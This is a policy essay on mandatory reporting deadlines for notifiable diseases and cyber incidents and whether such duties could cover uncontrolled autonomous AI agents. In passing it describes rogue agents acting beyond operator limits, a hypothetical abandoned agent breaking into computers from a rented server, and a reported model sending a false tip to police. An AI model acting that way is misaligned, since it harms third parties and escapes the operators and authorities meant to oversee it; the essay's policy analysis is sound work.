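# Mandatory reporting deadlines for diseases and cyber incidents, and whether they could apply to autonomous AI agents

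## What a reporting duty with a deadline consists of

A mandatory reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a certain kind of event within a fixed time. The most familiar duties concern disease, such as a doctor's duty to notify a public health office of a case of measles or cholera, often within a day. More recently, legislators have created similar duties to report computer break-ins, and in the last few years some have imposed reporting duties on companies that develop advanced AI.

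Autonomous AI agents do not fit easily into any of these. An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as running code or buying services, with little human supervision. It is a rogue agent if it acts outside what its operator instructed or allowed, or if no operator controls it. If a server host, a payment firm or an AI company came across an agent that nobody controlled, would any law require the company to report it to anyone, and by when?

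Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no US system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. A duty tends to arise only after a data breach, a loss that matters to investors or harm to consumers, or where a sector has its own rule. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, reached much the same conclusion in late November about agents that break out of their test environments. The EU and a few US states do place duties on developers of the most powerful models, but those duties do not cover server hosts or payment firms.

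Three kinds of company matter here because an agent needs computers, money to pay for them and a model. A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage over the internet. It can see who opened an account, how much machine time the account uses and where its traffic goes, but normally not what the customer's programs are for. A payment provider, such as a bank, a card processor or a cryptocurrency exchange, moves money and sees the payer, the payee and the amount. A model provider develops an AI model or sells access to one. It can log every request an agent sends to a model on the provider's own servers, but it can't see requests to a copy that someone has downloaded and runs elsewhere.

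### The parts of the duty

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and classified them along seven dimensions, such as the policy goal and the anonymity of reporters, but not speed. A duty with a deadline is more usefully divided into eight parts: who must report, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, who receives it, what it must contain, what happens to it afterwards, how the reporter is protected, and what the penalty is for failing to report.

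A covered entity is an organisation that a given law requires to report. A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable but may leave out whoever saw the event. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar mixture for AI, with mandatory reports from organisations alongside voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

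The trigger is the fact or state of knowledge that creates the duty to report. It may be suspicion, reasonable belief, confirmation or a finding of materiality. In US securities law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The more certainty a law requires, the later the clock starts. Under EU data protection law, for example, it starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), an organisation that hears of a possible breach may first investigate for a short period, and it counts as aware once it has established with reasonable certainty that a breach took place.

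A trigger also has to specify the kind of event, and AI agents have needed a new category. US federal guidance published in October 2026 defines this category, called a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts it with an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem because an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The guidance is voluntary, and its definition is hard to apply to an agent with no operator because it assumes that an operator set some limits.

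Near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite one hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Mandatory duties mostly cover severe harm and leave out near misses, which keeps the number of reports down but discards most of the evidence about what nearly goes wrong.

Loose wording in a trigger does measurable harm. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed the loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

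The reporting clock is the time the law allows between the trigger and the report. A short clock makes people report before they understand what happened, and *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the US standards institute, advises against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. The usual solution is to split the report. The covered entity sends an early warning, a short first notice before it has established the facts, and follows it with fuller reports. Financial supervisors already have a template with initial, intermediate and final phases, which the Bank for International Settlements summarises in *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*. Wei and Heim think phased reports may suit severe AI incidents too, since a government can decide from the first notice whether it needs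 to act. Phased reporting seems to meet most of the objection to short clocks, provided that nobody punishes a company for an early warning that turns out to be wrong.

The recipient can be a regulator with power to punish or an agency without it, though companies under a mandate usually report to regulators. Recipients also differ in whether they know anything about AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes some countries building a channel for AI incidents and others using an existing one. South Korea's only channel is its system for financial incidents, and most of India's provisions fall under cyber-incident reporting or the liability rules for online intermediaries. A financial channel may be a reasonable starting point for agents that buy their own servers.

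A report in the FIRE format states who is reporting, what happened, how the firm discovered it and how severe the effects are. A report on an agent incident needs more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Because such an incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses and memory reads, the paper recommends that the report reconstruct the whole sequence and describe the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy. The paper focuses on attacks on agents, but suggests that the same description could serve when an agent causes the incident itself. A cloud or payment provider could supply very little of this information.

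A report is of little use unless someone acts on it. The recipient may share the information with others in the industry, publish it, audit the company or take enforcement action. The NIST slides distinguish reporting, which tells an authority that something has happened, from incident response, which contains the damage. They also caution against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the capacity to respond.

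A safe harbour is a legal protection for those who report, for example from lawsuits or from use of the report against them. Without one, candour is risky because, as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The usual example of success is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it in place of the aviation regulator and removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. But protection does not produce reports by itself. The US rail regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, and by Wei and Heim's account only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part.

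A reporting duty therefore includes a penalty for failing to report, which is separate from any penalty for the event itself. The first encourages companies to report, but fining them for what a report reveals discourages it. This conflict is one reason for a pattern Wei and Heim found, that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account. There is some evidence that compulsion works. In a study they cite, mandatory reports of cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms took more care.

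### Reporting one's own incident and reporting someone else's

Most cyber reporting duties cover incidents that affect the reporter itself, such as a break-in on its network. A doctor who reports a case of measles, by contrast, is a third-party reporter, someone the law requires to report what they observe in a patient, customer or user.

The difference matters a great deal for uncontrolled agents, because a law about reporting one's own incidents can bind a rogue agent's operator only if it has one. Without an operator, the incident is only the victims' own. A victim may well have to report a break-in, but it may never learn that an AI agent was behind it. The remaining parties who could report are the companies that supply the agent.

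Compared with an organisation reporting its own incident, a third party has less reason to fear exposing its failures and more reason to fear losing a customer, breaching a confidence or wrongly accusing someone. A safe harbour for a cloud provider would therefore need to cover lawsuits by the customer it reported. The provider also cannot tell from constant use and paid bills whether a person is behind a server.

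Still, outsiders often hold information that never reaches an authority. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product took it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Outsiders often hold information about computer break-ins too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the intrusions that Google's security consultancy Mandiant investigated in 2025, reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. In many of the other cases, an outsider presumably had to tell them.

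### Where the time goes

Three things happen between an event and any official action: someone detects the event, someone decides that it is reportable, and someone sends the report. The reporting clock usually covers only the time between the decision and the report. Most clocks do not count the detection lag, which is the time between the event and the moment the party who must report notices it.

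For example, a law could give cloud providers 24 hours to report an agent running on their machines, starting when they reasonably believe that nobody controls it.

| Date | What happens | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An agent whose operator has abandoned it starts breaking into other companies' computers from a rented server | 0 |
| 10 June | A victim complains to the cloud provider, whose staff notice the server for the first time | 99 |
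| 24 June, 3 pm | After an investigation, the provider's lawyers conclude that nobody controls the agent, and the clock starts | 113 |
| 25 June, 11 am | The provider sends its report | 114 |
| 29 June | The authority asks other providers to look for the same agent | 118 |

The provider has met its deadline with four hours to spare, but the report arrives nearly four months after the event. A six-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 hours. Starting the clock on suspicion alone might have brought it forward by two weeks, if the staff had suspected an agent as soon as they read the complaint. Neither change would have shortened the first 99 days of the delay. If the provider deletes its logs after 90 days, the record of the agent's first day would already have been gone by the time anyone looked.

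All of these intervals are plausible. According to Hoefer, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. In Mandiant's cases the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired by foreign companies. Those workers may be the closer comparison for an agent that rents and pays for a server, since both look like ordinary business from outside. Kutscher also describes intruders who stayed for almost 400 days in organisations that kept logs for the standard 90 days. Keeping logs longer helps, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises a slow compromise.

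Public health researchers have measured the stages separately. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 outbreaks and other health events in five countries against a target of seven days to detect, one day to notify and seven days to complete the first response. Detection took a median of six days and at most 157, while notification took a median of zero days and at most 24. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. A support desk that has never come across a rogue agent is in roughly the same position. The countries chose which events to include, so the sample is not random.

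Sometimes, though, notification is the weaker step. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to mid-2025. Among those with usable dates, 85% met the target for detection but only 73% met the target for notification. A notification deadline matters more once people know what to look for.

### Confidential reports and public disclosure

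A law can require a confidential report to an authority without requiring public disclosure, or the reverse. The authority may or may not pass the report on, while public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, including investors, customers, rivals and attackers.

Companies can include more detail in a confidential report. Incident reports can contain network addresses and unfixed weaknesses, which is why, as BIS explains, the FIRE format stresses confidential handling. A company writing for the public has good reason to omit such details and have its lawyers review the rest. But a published report reaches people the authority would not think to contact. If one cloud provider finds an uncontrolled agent and reports it confidentially, the next provider the agent approaches will not hear about it unless the authority tells them.

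Companies can also warn one another directly. The NIST slides treat this information sharing as separate from reporting because it is continuous and runs in many directions, while a report usually goes one way, from industry to an authority. They also recommend that legislators avoid sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. If a provider had to file a formal report each time it told a competitor about an odd customer, it would probably stop sharing that information.

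## Notifiable-disease statutes: who must report, to whom and how fast

A notifiable disease is one that the law requires doctors, laboratories or others to report to a public health authority. Nearly all of these duties fall on someone other than the patient, including laboratories whose staff have never met the patient.

### Origins

The earliest such law in the timeline of *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance* dates from 1741, when the American colony of Rhode Island required tavern keepers to report contagious disease among their patrons. Tavern keepers had no medical training, but they took in strangers and could see which of them were ill. A company that rents out servers today is in a position closer to a tavern keeper's than a physician's.

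Michigan seems to have required disease reporting before its 1883 act, which histories of public health often name as the first statewide duty to report particular diseases. *Michigan State Board of Health*, a notice printed in December 1881, already mentions a law requiring householders and physicians to give notice of communicable diseases, and a $100 fine on a doctor who had not reported cases of diphtheria. Another notice, *A New Health Law in Michigan* (1889), cites the 1883 act for a different duty, that of the local health officer to attend promptly to every dangerous disease. By then, a doctor who failed to report at once forfeited between $50 and $100. A householder who wilfully neglected to report faced a $100 fine or, if it went unpaid, up to 90 days in the county jail.

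England's Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889 required both the head of the household and the attending doctor to notify the local medical officer of health in writing. The act applied automatically only in London, and local authorities elsewhere could choose whether to adopt it until Parliament made it compulsory throughout England in 1899. Doctors had to report once they became aware that a patient had a notifiable disease. English law now requires them to report earlier, when they suspect one.

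### The American arrangement

State law, not federal law, requires American doctors to report an ordinary case of measles. Every US jurisdiction requires physicians to report certain diseases to a local or state health officer, according to LSU Law Center's *Disease Control and the Physician–Patient Relationship*, and many extend the duty to nurses, dentists, veterinarians, laboratories, school officials and police officials. *Mandatory Reporting of Diseases and Conditions by Health Care Professionals and Laboratories* (Roush, Birkhead and colleagues, 1999) calls these reports essential data for assessing public health and notes that the rules may vary from state to state, as they still do. The Connecticut Department of Public Health (2026) asks for its standard case report within 12 hours. In Rhode Island, a statute published by the Rhode Island General Assembly binds every physician "or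 other person having knowledge of a case or suspected case", which on its plain wording includes people outside medicine.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, receives case data only after the health department does. The CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* distinguishes case reporting from case notification. In case reporting, the doctor, hospital or laboratory sends information about the patient to the health department, which uses it to control outbreaks, make sure patients get treatment and offer tests to people they may have infected. In case notification, the health department sends the CDC data about the case without the patient's identity.

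The law requires cases to be reported to health departments, but not passed on to CDC. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* explains that states notify the agency voluntarily, so a disease that a state does not make reportable may never appear in the national figures for that state. Some states therefore send nothing on coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection. Every state health department does notify CDC of cases, as do five territories, New York City and the District of Columbia, according to a CDC statement on OMB.report, a website that carries federal paperwork. Participation is much better than in the US rail regulator's voluntary scheme, but the comparison makes voluntary reporting look more effective than it is, because health departments are public bodies that already hold data others were legally required to send them.

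States also help write the national list of notifiable diseases, which the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the association of the states' disease investigators, reviews with the CDC every year. To add a disease, CSTE's members adopt a position statement. CSTE (2009) set out what the accompanying request must contain, including what purpose standard or immediate notification would serve and how the CDC would share the information. In a letter on the changes for 2026, the CDC announced two additions, including the death of a child from COVID-19.

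The current protocol, which the CDC (2026) put into effect on 1 January, sorts the list into three classes by urgency. For the most urgent, the state telephones the CDC's emergency operations centre within 4 hours and sends an electronic record by the next business day. This class includes smallpox, the SARS coronavirus and plague that someone may have released on purpose. For the second class, which includes measles, diphtheria, polio, human rabies and new strains of influenza A, the state calls within 24 hours. Everything else, from Lyme disease to tuberculosis, goes into the next routine electronic report.

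The deadline depends on the circumstances of the case as well as the disease. The state must call within 4 hours about anthrax from an unrecognised source, but within 24 hours if the patient is a farm worker who caught it naturally and is responding to treatment. Plague with no sign of intentional release needs only routine notification. The protocol also sets how certain the state must be about a case before it calls. Only confirmed cases of measles require a call, but the state must call about SARS before it has classified the case.

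### California's list

The California Department of Public Health's *Reportable Diseases and Conditions* requires every health care provider "knowing of or in attendance on a case or suspected case" to report it to the health officer of the county or city where the patient lives. Providers include physicians, nurses, midwives, dentists, veterinarians, school nurses and coroners. If no provider is attending, anyone who knows of a suspected case may report it but does not have to. In a hospital or clinic where several people may know of the same case, the administrator must set up a procedure to ensure that someone reports it.

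| Deadline for the provider | Examples |
|---|---|
| Immediately, by telephone | Anthrax, botulism, cholera, diphtheria, measles, plague, rabies, new strains of influenza, Ebola |
| One working day from identification | Hepatitis A, hantavirus, malaria, polio, syphilis, tuberculosis, whooping cough |
| Seven calendar days from identification | Hepatitis B, leprosy, Lyme disease, mumps, rubella, tetanus |

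Reporting deadlines depend on more than how deadly a disease is. Scombroid poisoning, a usually mild illness from badly stored fish, requires an immediate call, while polio has a deadline of one working day. Presumably a quick call can stop a shop from selling the rest of the fish. A single case of food poisoning also has a deadline of one working day, but two or more cases from separate households that seem to share a source require an immediate call.

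The last two entries on the list cover unforeseen threats by requiring a provider to telephone immediately about any unusual disease and about an outbreak of any disease, listed or not. The California Department of Public Health's *DPH-24-010 Reportable Disease Changes* (2024), which contains the text of the regulations, defines an unusual disease as a rare or newly emerging one that the provider has reason to believe could be caused by an infectious agent or microbial toxin. An outbreak means more cases than usual for a given place and group of people, so even one case of a disease long absent from a population may count.

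The provider's report must include, if known, the patient's name, address, occupation, Social Security number and date of birth, the dates of onset and diagnosis, and whether the patient is pregnant or in hospital. Much of this helps the health officer find the patient and the people around them. A cloud provider reporting an AI agent would have the account details but no equivalent for most of these entries.

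Laboratories have their own list and deadlines. The California Department of Public Health's *Reportable Conditions* (2025) gives them one hour to telephone about the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, and one working day to report the rest, including measles. The hour starts when the laboratory gives the doctor the result, so a laboratory that was slow to tell the doctor would not be late under this rule. For some of the most dangerous diseases, though, the laboratory must telephone the state for instructions as soon as it receives a specimen from a suspected case, before testing it.

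### One suspected case of measles

Suppose a doctor in California sees a child on a Monday morning with a fever, a cough and a spreading rash. The times below are invented, but the duties come from current California and national rules.

| Time | What happens | Hours since suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 am | The doctor decides that the child probably has measles, telephones the county health officer and takes a swab | 0 |
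| Monday, 10.30 am | The health officer telephones the state health department, which must hear of suspected cases immediately too | 0.5 |
| Monday, 2 pm | County staff start calling the people who shared the waiting room with the child | 4 |
| Tuesday, 4 pm | The laboratory finds the virus and tells the doctor, which confirms the case | 30 |
| Wednesday, 4 pm | The laboratory's time to report to the county runs out, and so does the state's time to telephone the CDC | 54 |
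| The next scheduled transmission | The state sends the CDC an electronic record without the child's name | Varies |

Monday's report was urgent because a dose of measles vaccine can still protect an exposed person if they receive it within about 72 hours of exposure. If the doctor had waited for the laboratory result, 30 of those hours would have passed before the county could call anyone who had been in the waiting room. The law can do less for people the child met earlier, because measles is infectious from about four days before the rash appears and no reporting deadline includes those days.

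By the time the CDC must be notified of the case, the county has been working on it for two days, so a delay at the national level matters less than a delay in the clinic, at least for a single case. The CDC can look for links between cases in different states. The federal government would have to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event might be an international emergency, but one child with measles would not normally qualify.

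Wednesday's two deadlines can conflict. If the state's 24 hours run from the laboratory's finding, a laboratory that took its full working day to report would leave the state no time to make its call. If the finding came on a Friday, the laboratory would have until Monday, two days after the state's deadline had passed. The early report of suspicion makes this less serious, because the county already knows about the child and is waiting for the result.

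### England and Germany

In England, the *Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010* require a doctor who has "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that a patient has a listed disease to notify the local authority's proper officer, an official appointed for the purpose. The written notice is due within three days, counting the day the doctor forms the suspicion. In urgent cases, the doctor must also tell the officer orally as soon as reasonably practicable. The local authority then has three days to inform the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the national body. A routine case that a doctor suspects on Monday could therefore legally reach UKHSA as late as Friday.

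In practice, reporting is faster and more direct. The UK Health Security Agency's *Notifiable diseases and how to report them* asks doctors to report to the agency, by telephone within 24 hours if the disease is urgent and through an online service within three days in every case. It lists measles as urgent, so in the example above, an English doctor would have had to call the agency's local team by Tuesday morning. The national agency would have known of a suspected case a day before the CDC was due to receive a report of a confirmed one.

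Laboratories in England must report most of the organisms on their list within seven days, and the virus that causes COVID-19 within 24 hours. Like doctors, they must report urgent cases orally as soon as they reasonably can. As in California, the doctor's duty extends beyond the list to any infection that the doctor thinks could cause significant harm to human health, and to contamination, for instance with chemicals or radiation. Welsh Assembly Government's *Health Protection Legislation (Wales) Guidance 2010* (2010), which explains a parallel set of rules, gives SARS and polonium-210 as examples of the previously unknown threats that the newer legislation lets authorities deal with.

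Germany's Infection Protection Act, in force since 2001, sets a stricter deadline. A report that names the patient must reach the local health office within 24 hours of the reporter learning the facts. Doctors must report some diseases, including measles, on suspicion, while laboratories work from a separate list of pathogens. The reporter may not delay the report because details are missing, and must send additions and corrections as they become available, so the first report is in effect an early warning. The local office passes the case to the state authority, which passes it to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. Laboratories report HIV and syphilis directly to the institute, without the patient's name.

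### Suspicion as the trigger

In all three countries, the doctor's reporting deadline starts running before the diagnosis is certain. The Welsh Assembly Government explains that doctors should not wait for laboratory results because notification exists mainly so that officials can investigate and respond promptly, and only secondarily to provide statistics. Waiting for confirmation would make more sense if statistics were the main purpose, which may be why the CDC accepts only confirmed cases of so many diseases.

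California defines a suspected case as a person whom the provider believes, after weighing the signs and any laboratory evidence, "to probably have" the disease. England's "reasonable grounds" standard seems lower, though a child with a fever and a typical rash would probably meet both. For an unusual disease, California requires only reason to believe that an infectious agent could possibly be the cause. The lower standard makes sense because nobody can say that a patient probably has a disease with no name and no test. The first cloud provider to encounter a new kind of rogue agent would have the same difficulty.

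A trigger this early produces false alarms, since many infections other than measles cause a fever and a rash. Health departments can tolerate them because checking a suspected case takes some telephone calls and a laboratory test, which usually confirms or rules out the disease within days. The same trigger would be harder to defend if no test could show whether the suspicion was right.

### Two reporters for one case

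The doctor and the laboratory often report the same patient. This duplication is deliberate, because if one fails to report, the health department may still learn of the case from the other. The doctor can report before there is a test result and knows when the symptoms began, where the patient works and who lives with the patient. The laboratory identifies the organism and can report it automatically, without relying on someone to remember.

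In English law, doctors and laboratories have separate duties to report. A doctor need not notify a case if it is reasonably certain that another doctor already has, and the same exemption applies between laboratories. But a doctor must still notify a case that a laboratory has reported, and vice versa. The lists of what each must report also differ. When hantavirus, a rare infection that people usually catch from rodents, broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius in spring 2026, English laboratories already had to report the virus, but the list for doctors did not mention the disease.

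In March 2026, Colorado stopped requiring doctors to report 18 pathogens that laboratories also report, according to Colorado Medical Society's *Revised disease reporting regulations, webpage, and posters*. This saves doctors work, but the health department no longer has a second source if a laboratory misses one of these cases, and it cannot count on hearing of a case before the test.

### Grading the deadlines and changing the list

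If every disease had the same short deadline, urgent reports would be harder to spot among routine ones, such as those of Lyme disease. England's regulations leave some of the decision about urgency to the doctor, who must consider the nature of the disease, how easily it spreads, how people can prevent or control its spread, and the patient's age, sex and occupation. By the same reasoning, the UKHSA's list classes tuberculosis as routine unless the patient is a healthcare worker, the strain resists several drugs or there may be a cluster, and it classes food poisoning as urgent when it is part of an outbreak.

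Officials revise the deadlines as well as the list of diseases. In June 2025 the California Department of Public Health (2025) wrote to providers that the deadline for reporting human brucellosis had changed from immediately to one working day, and the deadline for legionellosis from a week to a day. Melioidosis, a bacterial infection, was added to the list with an immediate deadline, and COVID-19 stayed on it only for hospitalized patients.

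The Health and Safety Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), lets the California Department of Public Health make such changes at any time after consulting local health officers, without the usual rulemaking procedure. The department's file for the 2025 changes, *DPH-24-010 Title 17 Reportable Disease Update*, records no public notice, hearing or comment period. Even so, the letter to providers came more than six months after the December 2024 text. Cities can also add diseases, and the City of Long Beach's *Reportable Diseases and Conditions* (2026) includes norovirus in food workers.

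Each change to England's lists requires new regulations, but ministers can make them quickly. *The Health Protection (Notification) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* added eight diseases to the doctors' list, including chickenpox and Middle East respiratory syndrome, and ten organisms to the laboratories' list. The minister signed them on 5 March and they took effect on 6 April.

The hantavirus outbreak led to a much faster change. The disease became notifiable in England at 6 pm on 18 May 2026, eight days after the last British passengers left the ship for home. St Helena, a British territory in the South Atlantic, had acted earlier. St Helena Government's *Notifiable Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) was made on 6 May and came into force three days later. In Ireland, Irish Statute Book's *Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) put hantavirus among the diseases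 that require immediate preliminary notice.

The English amendment may not have changed what doctors did. Hodgson (2026), the health minister responsible, told Parliament that doctors had probably notified cases reliably already, and that the amendment put their legal obligation beyond doubt. The general duty to report any infection that could cause significant harm presumably covered the first patients. A general duty like this applies to a new disease before the law names it, and once the disease is named, doctors no longer have to judge whether the duty applies.

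### Privacy, immunity and penalties

A doctor who reports a patient discloses confidential medical information, usually without asking the patient, so the law has to permit this explicitly. In the United States, the federal privacy rule under HIPAA, the main health-records statute, allows disclosure to a public health authority without the patient's authorisation. England has a similar exception in 2002 regulations on the control of patient information.

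The exception limits what the recipient may do with the information. In California the local health officer receives it in confidence and must pass it to other health officials who need it to establish the cause of a disease or stop its spread. During an investigation the officer may also disclose personal details to others if this is necessary to prevent further cases. For purposes such as research, the officer may share data that nobody can link to the patient. Without written consent, officials may not reveal that a patient has sought treatment for drug or alcohol abuse at a federally assisted programme. The CDC doesn't receive names, because it needs to count cases but not to visit patients.

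Many US states also protect people who report diseases from lawsuits. Iowa, for example, gives immunity from civil and criminal liability to anyone who files a disease report reasonably and in good faith. This protection matters most when the law requires reports of suspected cases, because some of those reports will be wrong and a patient might otherwise sue.

Failure to report can carry a penalty, usually a modest one. In California it is a misdemeanour, and the state medical board can also issue a citation and fine. The state health department can add diseases to the list quickly, but nobody can be penalised for failing to report a new one until at least six months after the department has told them about it. In England, a laboratory that fails to report without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, but the regulations contain no matching offence for doctors. Germany allows administrative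 fines of up to €25,000.

Authorities seem to use these powers rarely. A health officer depends on the same doctors for future reports, and would have to prove that a doctor suspected a disease and when. This is easy if the doctor ordered a measles test and told nobody, but much harder if the doctor never suspected measles, in which case the doctor has usually broken no reporting duty.

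## Are disease-reporting deadlines met, and do they help?

In studies that checked disease-reporting systems against a deadline, about half of the systems missed it for more than a fifth of cases. Many other cases are never reported to a health department. Stricter laws have made reporting faster in at least two countries, but the longest delay is usually between the first symptoms and the diagnosis, before the reporting period begins.

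### How many cases reach a health department

*Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 US studies from 1970 to 1999, which covered 21 diseases. Completeness, the share of cases that doctors and laboratories report, ranged from 9% to 99%, depending mostly on the disease. It averaged 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases and 49% for the other diseases. Many health departments have staff who look for cases in the first group, which probably explains much of the difference.

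Later results from North Carolina were worse. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) compared diagnoses in eight health systems with reports to the state. For 49 of 53 diseases, the state received reports of fewer than half of the diagnosed cases. Some of the diagnosis codes were presumably wrong (they include three cases of yellow fever), so the true reporting rates may be higher.

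Most infections would go unreported even if doctors and laboratories complied perfectly. *Lesson 5* of a CDC training course uses data from a 1975 study to follow 100 infections with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea.

| Stage | People remaining | Days since first symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | |
| Have symptoms | 76 | |
| See a doctor | 28 | |
| Give a sample for testing | 9 | 7 |
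| Test positive | 7 | 10 |
| Local health department receives a report | 6 | 11 |
| CDC receives a report | 6 | 29 |

Of the 94 infections that the health department never heard about, only one had an unreported positive test. The local report took only one of the first 11 days. A deadline might, however, have shortened the 18 days between the local department and the CDC.

### How fast the reports arrive

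In *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, Jajosky and Groseclose (2004) measured how long reports of seven diseases took to enter the US national system from 1999 to 2001. The median time from first symptoms ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. They compared these delays with each disease's incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, as a rough guide to how soon the next people would fall ill. States reported 62% of hepatitis A cases within one incubation period (30 days), but only 23% of meningococcal cases within one incubation period (four days).

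Reporting times varied widely between states. For meningococcal disease, the median time from laboratory result to national report was two days in one state and 117 in another. Jajosky and Groseclose judged the data good enough for following trends but, except for hepatitis A, too slow for detecting an outbreak that crossed state lines. They excluded 26% of the records, mostly because the dates were unusable. Their figures also combine the doctor's delay with the state's, so readers can't tell who was late.

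*Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) reviews 48 studies from 17 countries. It counts a system as sufficiently timely if at least 80% of reports arrive by the deadline, and as insufficient if fewer than half do. Of the 39 studies that set a deadline, 11 described a sufficient system and 12 an insufficient one, while the rest fell in between or had mixed results. Systems that relied on doctors alone did worst, with five of ten insufficient, while those that involved laboratories did better.

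Longer deadlines are easier to meet. In these studies, the time allowed for a local report ranged from one day to three weeks, and four of the 11 sufficient systems had one of the longer deadlines. Readers can therefore infer little about speed from the percentage of reports made on time unless they also know the deadline.

### Why doctors do not report

Some doctors don't know that they have to report diseases. In *Notifiable disease reporting among public sector physicians in Nigeria*, a survey of 245 doctors, 29% said an obstacle was not knowing that they should report or which diseases to report, and 26% cited not knowing how or to whom to report. About a fifth said that doctors were too busy, and nearly as many believed the government would do nothing with a report. Lack of knowledge was also the most frequently cited barrier in *From habits of attrition to modes of inclusion*, a review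 of studies on reporting by private practitioners, though only eight studies, a fifth of the total, cited it.

Other doctors misunderstand when they have to report. *Barriers to disease notification among primary healthcare physicians in West Bank, Palestine*, a 2026 survey of 223 doctors, found that about 60% wrongly believed they needed laboratory confirmation before notifying. Starting the deadline at suspicion doesn't speed up reports from doctors who wait for a test because they think the law requires one. The surveyed doctors' most common complaint was lack of time and too much work.

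The effort of reporting is also an obstacle for support staff, who fill in the form instead of the doctor in many US clinics. *Notifiable condition reporting practices* identifies their main difficulty as getting the patient's data without interrupting their other tasks. Doctors also commonly worry about breaking a patient's confidence, or assume that the laboratory will report the case. That assumption is often correct, which makes it hard to discourage.

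Surveys of health workers overstate how often they report diseases, because someone who doesn't know that a disease is notifiable would not count it among the cases they should have reported. *Health care providers' compliance with the notifiable diseases surveillance system* found that 92% of South African health workers who had diagnosed a notifiable disease in the previous year said they had reported it. Even so, some doctors say they never report. *Private doctors' practices, knowledge, and attitude to reporting of communicable diseases*, a national survey in Taiwan, found that 66 of the 406 doctors who had diagnosed a reportable disease said they had never reported one.

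Penalties could deter a doctor who knowingly ignores the duty to report, but they do little when the doctor doesn't know about the duty or the form is badly designed. There is almost no evidence on whether penalties work. *Notifiable Diseases*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that no information is available on whether anyone in the United States has been charged with failing to report.

### What automation changed

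*A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting* (Overhage, Grannis and McDonald, 2008) examined two methods of reporting diseases in Indianapolis over the first three months of 2001. In the first, doctors, hospitals and laboratories sent legally required reports on paper, without being prompted. In the second, software read the test results from nine of the county's 13 hospitals, checked the code for each test and result against a CDC table of notifiable conditions, and sent any matches to the health departments daily.

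The software identified 4,625 cases, while the county's records of paper reports contained 944. Overhage and colleagues describe this as 4.4 times as many, but the ratio of the two counts is 4.9. Among the 818 cases that both methods identified, the software was 7.9 days earlier on average.

The legal duty was the same throughout, so the difference came from the method of reporting. For a paper report, someone had to notice the result, know that the condition was notifiable, find time to fill in a form and remember to send it. Overhage and colleagues give the example of a weekly search for positive results that nobody runs when the technician is on holiday. The software skipped these steps. It cost about $40,000 to develop and almost nothing to run, though matching each laboratory's test names to standard codes took one person about six months.

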